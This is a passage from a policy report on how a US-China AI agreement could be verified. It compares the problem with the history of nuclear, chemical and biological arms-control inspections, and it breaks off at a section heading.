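An inspector with enough access to confirm that a company is following the rules can usually see other sensitive information too. American companies fear losing their training methods, and inspections could expose military secrets because both militaries use commercial models and data centres. The tests may also need to be secret, since a test of whether a model knows how to make a pathogen contains some of that knowledge.

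Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. A company would bring the code and data for a disputed job, and the centre would check them against the codes the company handed over when it ran the job. It would then run the other side's secret tests and report only whether the job had broken the rules. In principle, neither country would learn the other's secrets. Nobody has built such a centre, and each side would suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. Money probably isn't the obstacle. According to IFP, RAND, a research organisation, estimated that a first version of a highly secure data centre for a different purpose would cost $37 million to $50 million.

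AI Frontiers thinks companies exaggerate how much inspections would harm them, because secrets already leak when staff change jobs, researchers publish and spies steal. This is partly right, but an occasional theft gives a rival much less than permanent access to everything would. And if secrets leaked as freely as AI Frontiers suggests, each government could already check the other by spying. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding Chinese computing sites, in case Washington needs an agreement before the technology is ready.

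Sovereignty may be a harder problem than secrecy. The Trump administration would be very unlikely to accept an international inspectorate, and persuading Congress to accept inspection by China alone would be no easier. Other fields offer precedents. Nuclear inspectors already count uranium in other countries' plants, and chemical-weapons inspectors use managed access, which lets a site cover anything irrelevant to the inspection.

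The lower the limit, the more places inspectors have to visit. One proposed agreement would require monitoring of any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s, including those at university laboratories and quite small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal and sovereignty problems or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Falling compute needs and copied software

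Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and 10,000 H100s could train it in a month instead of ten. Newer chips also do more work for the same power, so the site would shrink. To keep covering equally dangerous models, the two governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly. Eventually a forbidden run would fit in a building that looks like a supermarket in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten call this stage the enforcement breaking point.

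Engineers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. If that becomes efficient, inspectors can no longer ignore small sites. Harack and colleagues assume the worst on both trends and still think verification is possible, because they would monitor small data centres as well as large ones. That makes the agreement more robust but much more intrusive. Because of these trends, a limit that made sense at signing may be useless five years later, so it should probably have an expiry date or a scheduled review.

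Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a quicker way around a limit on computing, and counting chips wouldn't detect it. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to the American lead, which it puts at roughly eight months now.

Stealing a model takes even less computing. Unlike chips, which are hard to make and impossible to copy, a trained model is a set of files. IFP says American companies can't currently stop a well-equipped foreign state from stealing their models. A country could therefore obey a training limit and still steal a model that exceeded it, if the other country had cheated or had trained the model before the limit took effect. Inspectors would find no violation at the first country's declared sites.

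Running a stolen model for millions of users would still take many chips, which a registry could help to find, but running it for a few dozen hackers would not take many. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and no government can recall the copies once it is released, so a safety check has to come before release.

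## The nuclear bargain: reactors in exchange for inspection

Nuclear energy was the first dual-use technology for which governments tried to combine commercial incentives with international control. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own every such reactor, but the proposal failed within a year. The United States later settled for helping countries build reactors if they let inspectors in, and that bargain is still in force.

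### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, chaired the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Historians call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

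In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started by looking for a system of inspection and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. A single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors also couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

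The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped to get the raw materials, turn them into plutonium or uranium-235, or make a weapon. The Authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could keep medical tracers, small research reactors, and power stations that ran on "denatured" material, which the consultants thought unsuitable for bombs.

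This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any secret mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove that its owner wants a bomb. Uranium was an ideal point of control because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction. However, the consultants were too hopeful about denaturing, because no practical additive makes plutonium useless for weapons.

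President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. The consultants had left these out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted Moscow, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In his 14 June speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded punishment that no country could veto. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

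The veto was probably the wrong thing to fight over. Acheson and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, regardless of the UN's voting rules.

### Who would go first

Baruch's plan would take effect in stages. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and take control of it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only when the whole system worked. Until then the American plants would stay in the United States, so the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed. Baruch had little room to change this order because two leading senators, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, insisted on stages, according to minutes in the State Department's files.

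Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the order of steps was unfair. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn.

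Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces, would ban atomic weapons and require every member to destroy its stockpile within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. The draft contained nothing on inspection. Under it, the United States, which was bringing its troops home from Europe while Soviet troops stayed, would have given up its main advantage in exchange for a promise. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it hid the basic issue of inspection.

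Moscow later made some concessions. In June 1947 it accepted periodic inspection of atomic plants, and in 1948 it offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time. But governments would still own the plants, the arrangement the American consultants had rejected, and the inspectors could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

The American concession was also easier to reverse. The United States could build new bombs after dismantling its old ones, because it would still know how, while the Soviet Union couldn't make foreigners forget what they had seen in its mines and laboratories. So the Soviet Union had more reason to fear going first. The United States faced a smaller version of the same problem, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to one year out of five.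 An AI agreement would have this problem too. Inspectors would still know what they had learned about a company's methods even if the company resumed a paused training run within days.

A fairer order would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one to two decades, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes, so sharing did not seem urgent. The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could still block them in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested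 its first bomb in August 1949.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. On 8 December President Eisenhower offered the UN a plan that was much easier to accept, called Atoms for Peace. Governments would donate uranium to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for power, farming and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 but never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had described, mainly because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Its lasting job was to check that those customers were not making bombs.

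The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this practice into a general rule. American and Soviet diplomats wrote much of it together during the Vietnam War. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Both governments wanted fewer nuclear states, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb.

| Article | Promise | Who makes it |
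|---|---|---|
| I | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China |
| II | Not to acquire nuclear weapons | All other members |
| III | To accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material, and to export only where such inspection applies | All other members for inspection, every member for exports |
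| IV | To share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible | Members able to do so |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Every member, though mainly the five |
| X | To give three months' notice before leaving, and only if extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests | Any member that leaves |

States without nuclear weapons made the promises in Articles II and III in return for those in Articles IV and VI. The exchange was uneven, because inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but nobody can measure whether a nuclear power is negotiating disarmament in good faith. The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty survived this growth, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Most of them were getting some assurance that their neighbours were not building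 bombs, which was more valuable to them than reactors.

### What the inspectors count

Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. Each plant reports what it received, what it shipped and what it still holds, and inspectors weigh, count and sample the material to check the reports. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes places where inspectors can count whole items, such as the fuel assemblies in most reactors, from places where the material is loose powder, liquid or gas.

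The agency bases its inspection goals on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The table lists the current figures from *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and the agency's usual goals for how soon it should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
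|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Ordinary reactor fuel is about 4 per cent uranium-235, so 75 kg of the isotope means nearly two tonnes of fuel.

The detection goals are based on the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency estimates that the conversion takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal. With a one-month goal, the alarm could come after the parts were finished.

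Nuclear material in bulk form is hard to account for. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency takes inventory more often at such plants and keeps inspectors there, but it cannot rely on the accounts alone.

### India, Iraq and North Korea

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had donated. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water and trained Indian scientists. India had promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its agreement with Canada did not provide for international inspection. Canada and the United States had provided the incentive first and left the condition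 vague. Seven nuclear supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London to agree on which exports they would sell only under inspection.

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspection, but after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that the agency had been visiting about twice a year. On those visits, inspectors had checked only the material that Iraq declared. One of Iraq's methods used giant electromagnets, which the Americans had tried in the 1940s and dropped as inefficient. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a factory because its technology was too new, but few experts expected anyone to use a method this old.

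In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that signs it must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. Signing is voluntary, and according to the IAEA, 136 countries had a protocol in force by about 2021. The agency also complained that its funding had not kept up with its work.

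Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, when the agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme until October 2006, three years after the country left the treaty and five days after its first nuclear test. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaching its inspection agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Both cases support Baruch's argument about penalties, because the agency responded seriously but the UN did not deliver the swift, certain punishment he wanted.

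The results are still better than most people expected in the 1960s. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. South Africa dismantled six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its records. Hiroshima for Peace describes how Argentina and Brazil, which had competing nuclear programmes, inspect each other through a joint agency. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for two rivals checking each other's civilian industry, though neither had a bomb to give up.

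### China joins

China spent more than two decades denouncing the treaty as a device to protect the superpowers' monopoly. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the treaty in March 1992. Because China had first tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, it could join as a nuclear-weapon state and keep its arsenal.

China joined because it wanted foreign reactors and wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It also faced being the only one of the five outside the treaty after France announced in June 1991 that it would sign. Membership gave China a recognised status and required it to give up little beyond some freedom to export. That restriction mattered because American officials believed China had helped Pakistan's bomb programme. China later went further than the treaty required. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring an Additional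 Protocol into force, and in 2004 it joined the suppliers' group that had grown out of the London meetings.

This history suggests that Beijing will accept rules written by others if the rules treat China as a leading power. An AI agreement that made the United States an inspector and China a country to be inspected would have little chance.

Inspectors have never had much access to either country. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only under "voluntary offers", and the agency's conclusions for 2024 covered "selected facilities" in each, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Those facilities do not include American or Chinese weapons plants.

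### Chips compared with plutonium

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA one day, and the American-led partnership proposed in 2025 borrowed from both the agency and the treaty. The comparison works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips come from a few very expensive factories, where governments can start tracking them. Chips are easier to count than uranium powder, which has to be weighed, because each chip is a separate item.

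The IAEA's two main numbers apply less well to AI. A country could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a year on about 8,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, so 8,000 chips would be a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, some 2,500 times that number. The threshold would also keep falling as training became more efficient, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

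Conversion time is close to zero, since a data centre can switch from answering customers to training a model in hours. But the training run takes time, so inspectors could detect it while it is under way. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations lasts about 29 days, so monthly inspections, which would meet the agency's goals for plutonium, could miss it entirely.

Nuclear suppliers can also sell fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235, which runs a reactor but can't be used in a bomb. A country that wants weapons has to enrich the fuel further or extract plutonium from it after use. AI has no such natural barrier. The nearest equivalent is Scher and Thiergart's proposal to link chips only in small groups that can't efficiently train a large model.

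The nuclear comparison fails for model weights. Nuclear accounting works because material taken from one place is missing from it, so the next stocktaking should reveal a theft of 8 kg of plutonium. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing and the theft might never be discovered.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Private companies lead AI development, while governments ran nuclear programmes, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapon did. They also think that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after being attacked, and see no obvious limit like this for AI. If they are right, this is the most serious objection, because neither rival would ever have enough AI capability. In 2021 they also counted AI as far more open than nuclear technology, but this is less true now that the leading American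 companies keep their best models secret and Washington has restricted foreign access to some of them.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, from the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history supports this, since the IAEA got much further with inspections than Baruch did with ownership. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, but calls that surrender largely symbolic in arms control. It is hard to call it symbolic when 300 foreigners are in one factory questioning the staff.

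### Who accepted the limits

The nuclear bargain mostly constrained countries that had no nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow wrote the rules, inspectors visited other countries' reactors, and the two arsenals kept growing. Separate agreements limited the superpowers' weapons, beginning with SALT in 1972. Each side could check the other's compliance with the SALT agreements by satellite, without entering its factories.

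The United States and China could offer the same bargain with AI, supplying chips, models and training to countries that let inspectors into their large data centres and refusing them to countries that did not. This would combine American incentives with a multilateral framework more fully than anything the two governments have discussed. Both would gain customers and have fewer countries to worry about. Washington already does part of this alone by requiring licences and monthly reports for chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil.

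China would find the offer awkward, because it has told developing countries that its own AI organisation will protect them from exclusion. India would probably object most loudly, since it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that the treaty divided the world into countries that could have the bomb and countries that could not. Open-weight models would also weaken the offer, since a government can download one without accepting inspections. Above all, the two countries with the strongest AI would still be racing each other, as the nuclear powers were in 1968.

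## Inspecting private industry: the chemical and biological weapons conventions

International inspectors have little access to American or Chinese nuclear plants, but they regularly visit private chemical companies in both countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, bans chemical weapons, and its inspectors check compliance at commercial factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States and China belong to both. Chemical companies helped design the inspections they now receive, while the American drug industry lobbied against a plan for biological inspections, and AI companies could likewise support inspections or oppose them.

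### Lists, declarations and routine visits

The chemical treaty defines a weapon by its owner's intended use. In the treaty text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which employs the inspectors), any toxic chemical is a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in amounts that fit that purpose. The definition therefore covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with one of these, epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW's director-general confirmed that using it to kill counts as using a chemical weapon.

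The lists determine which companies must report and which can be inspected. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. The table covers the remaining chemicals, which mostly have ordinary commercial uses.

| Category | Example | Report if a site makes more than | Inspect if more than | Notice | Longest visit | Visits in 2025 |
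|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

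Companies report to an office in their own government, which sends the figures to The Hague every year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, companies need to give only a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor who saw the form would learn little.

Most visits are to plants in the last row, which make no listed chemicals but have equipment that could. Software picks these plants at random, giving more weight to riskier ones. The inspectors tour the site and may look at its records, mainly to confirm that it isn't making a Schedule 1 chemical. They seldom take samples. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions only six sampling missions for all of 2025.

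The treaty also caps visits to plants in the last two rows of the table at 20 a year per country, however many such plants the country has. In a country with 1,000 of them, the average plant has a 2 per cent chance of a visit in any year and an 18 per cent chance over a decade. That is probably enough to make careless companies follow the rules, but it wouldn't deter a government determined to cheat.

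Inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries in 2025, including 11 to Schedule 1 sites, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, when visits would return to their pre-pandemic level. The director-general warned in March that travel costs and insecurity might prevent them from reaching the 2026 figure. The organisation is also short of money, as members paid their dues so late in 2025 that it had used up its reserve fund by October.

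### Managed access

Under managed access, a site can protect its secrets during an inspection. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask the inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. They can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so the inspectors don't learn what else a sample contains.

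In return, the government has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is harmless. It might lift part of a cover, or let one inspector look into a room from the doorway.

The limited sample test is the best idea here for AI, and the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would work in much the same way. But the chemical test depends on a list of forbidden molecules and an instrument that can detect them, and no instrument can detect a dangerous model.

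### Challenge inspections

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere on the other's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The accused government gets as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so no single government has a veto. The accused government can argue about the site's boundary and what the inspectors will see, but must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

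A site could therefore have about five days to clean up. To limit this, inspectors watch the exits and can check departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. That exemption would matter more for AI than for chemical weapons, because an employee could carry a model out on a drive, while a nerve-agent plant is too large to carry.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has to hand over its evidence, which may expose its spies, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW's staff can't open a case on their own initiative. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons and announced sanctions, but did not ask for an inspection. Benin, Chad and Mauritania used a milder procedure to ask Sudan to clarify the allegations. In November 2026 Britain was still urging Sudan to finish its own investigation,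 according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

Syria shows what happens when declarations are false and nobody uses the stronger inspection power. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything it declared. They reported for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not work freely in the country until Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. More than 100 sites may have been part of the programme. The work has been difficult even with a friendly government. In August 2025 Syrian experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a base near Aleppo. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard on 24 December.

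Russia is a worse case. It finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW supervision in September 2017, and Britain holds it responsible for the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury less than six months later. Russia denies responsibility.

Even so, by July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed every declared stockpile, some 72,000 tonnes. Governments complied with that part of the treaty because inspectors were present throughout and few armies still wanted the weapons, whereas many armies want AI.

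### Why companies wanted the treaty

Since April 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Anyone selling Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating who will use them and for what. Staying out therefore puts a country's chemical industry at a disadvantage. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

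The rule mattered in Washington in 1997, when the treaty was about to take effect and the Senate had not yet approved it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, but it gave a powerful business lobby a reason to argue for an arms treaty. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

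The companies had worked on the treaty long before that. Iraq had made poison gas in the 1980s partly with chemicals from Western suppliers, and the industry feared disgrace and a patchwork of national export bans. Industry representatives from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva, and companies opened their plants for practice inspections. Governments also rehearsed challenge inspections, the harder kind, and a United Nations list of negotiating papers includes a Spanish report of June 1992 on one such trial. The industry's influence shows in the treaty's broad production ranges, caps on visits and managed access.

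The treaty gave China a different benefit by obliging Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left there in the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, inspectors had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. China's delegation complains that Japan has missed its deadline four times and may miss the next one, in 2027, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). China also objects to the growing use of votes in place of consensus. A senior Chinese diplomat quoted by China Daily (2025) blamed a "growing tendency toward politicization and division" in the organisation.

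The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing treaty to the bargain behind a joint doctrine. American companies kept their markets, and China got a multilateral body with rules it could use. But neither country gave the other anything for joining, and the benefits came from a treaty that almost every country had signed.

### The exceptions in American law

Congress weakened the inspections in the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. It also bars samples from leaving the United States for analysis, although the treaty provides for outside laboratories when results are unclear, and eases the reporting rules for mixtures that contain a low concentration of a listed chemical.

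The law also requires a warrant if a plant's owner won't admit the inspectors. This fits the treaty better, since the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches. The president's right to refuse an inspection conflicts with the treaty, which lets a government shield secrets during a challenge inspection but obliges it to permit the inspection.

Critics warned that every other government could claim the same exceptions. No president is known to have used the right to refuse an inspection, so the harm has mostly been the example the United States sets. Congress would probably want the same clauses in any law on AI inspections, and Beijing would then want them too.

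### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and no independent body to inspect them (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't send them.

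The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost at once, although it was one of the three governments, with the United States and Britain, that kept the official copies. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

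Routine visits might not have exposed Biopreparat, since a fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon can also make a vaccine. But Moscow would have had to declare dozens of sites and keep its staff's stories consistent, and scientists like Pasechnik could have talked to inspectors.

### The protocol that Washington rejected

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the treaty needed a way to check compliance. Negotiators began work on an additional protocol in 1995, and in the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would make short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with two weeks' notice, and could also investigate suspected violations. Managed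 access would apply, as it does in chemical plants.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, even with changes. He argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because illegal work is too easy to hide in a legitimate laboratory, and that they would put American biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. The drug industry had warned for years about the risk to confidential information. A chemical company can let inspectors test for a list of forbidden substances, but a drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could steal with a swab.

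Supporters replied that nobody had expected the visits to catch every violation. Britain and its European partners thought declarations and visits would make cheating harder and riskier. Practice visits to industrial sites had also suggested to them that companies could protect their secrets. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who led the Federation of American Scientists' work on the treaty, pointed out that American negotiators had insisted on many of the limits that weakened the text.

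Mahley was right that two days in a laboratory, after two weeks' notice, would seldom reveal a weapons programme. But without these visits there would be no check at all, and the United States offered nothing of similar scope in their place. Six weeks later The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, both as defensive research. Officials may have had projects like these in mind when they spoke of biodefence secrets. At a conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

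### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members restarted the discussion in 2022 by setting up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The offer was surprising because his administration rejects international oversight of AI itself.

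The group made modest progress in February 2026 and more in August. By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent of its draft report was settled or close to it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because the nearly finished passage on verification only lists topics that future discussions might cover. The new bodies the draft would create are for scientific advice and for helping members with peaceful biology. Some members also want language against restrictions on technology transfers, which resembles China's complaint about American chip controls.

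Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if the group reached no agreement at its last session. That session will run from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). An agreement would give the half-century-old treaty slightly more institutional structure, but inspections would still be years away.

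The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. CBW Events notes that biological weapons still did not become widespread, though many people had feared they would. The ban was one reason, but the weapons are also slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them. AI has none of these drawbacks, so an AI ban without inspectors would probably be less effective.

### Which treaty AI laboratories resemble

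For an inspector, an AI laboratory resembles a biological laboratory more than a chemical plant. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons, which require reactors, storage tanks and lorries, and the chemicals leave traces. A sample that inspectors took in Syria in August 2025, eight months after Assad fell, still contained a warfare agent and its breakdown products. Bacteria, however, grow from a single vial, and staff can sterilise a fermenter in hours. Similarly, an engineer can copy an AI model in an afternoon and delete it in minutes.

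An AI company's secrets are more like a drug company's than a chemical company's. Patents already disclose much of what a chemical company knows, and a test for listed substances reveals little of the rest. An AI model is like a drug company's microbe, because a small file contains most of the value of years of work. Training methods may be even harder to protect, since an inspector could reveal some of them in a sentence.

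AI also changes faster than either field. Members of the chemical treaty first amended its lists in 2019, to add the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. A list of dangerous AI capabilities that took as long to update would describe models that were no longer advanced. An AI agreement would do better to copy the treaty's definition of weapons by their purpose, and add a list that inspectors can revise without reopening the agreement.

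The small number of sites is the one feature that makes AI easier to inspect. Thousands of chemical plants fall under the chemical weapons convention, and any hospital or university may have a biological laboratory. Perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, train frontier models in a limited number of very large data centres. Inspectors could stay at every site instead of visiting a few chosen at random. This advantage will shrink as smaller sites become able to train dangerous models.

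Large data centres could be covered by something like the chemical treaty, with declared capacity, regular visits and managed access. Inside the laboratories, where people write code and test models, inspectors would face the problems that Mahley described in 2001. American officials would surely repeat both of his objections about secrets.

Companies would also need a reason to want inspectors. In 1997 American chemical makers stood to lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. American AI companies face no such loss, because no equivalent AI treaty exists. But if the European Union, India and Japan agreed to buy advanced models only from inspected companies, American and Chinese developers would both have an export market to protect, and might start lobbying their governments for inspections.

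## Cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

In the 1990s, scientists from the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other and ran joint projects without a treaty or an inspectorate. Most of the work was on preventing the loss or theft of nuclear material. The programme lasted about four years and ended after a spying scandal that had little to do with it. The programme is probably the closest precedent for an exchange on AI safety, because the scientists shared know-how about a dangerous technology in which their governments were still competing.

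### How the exchanges began

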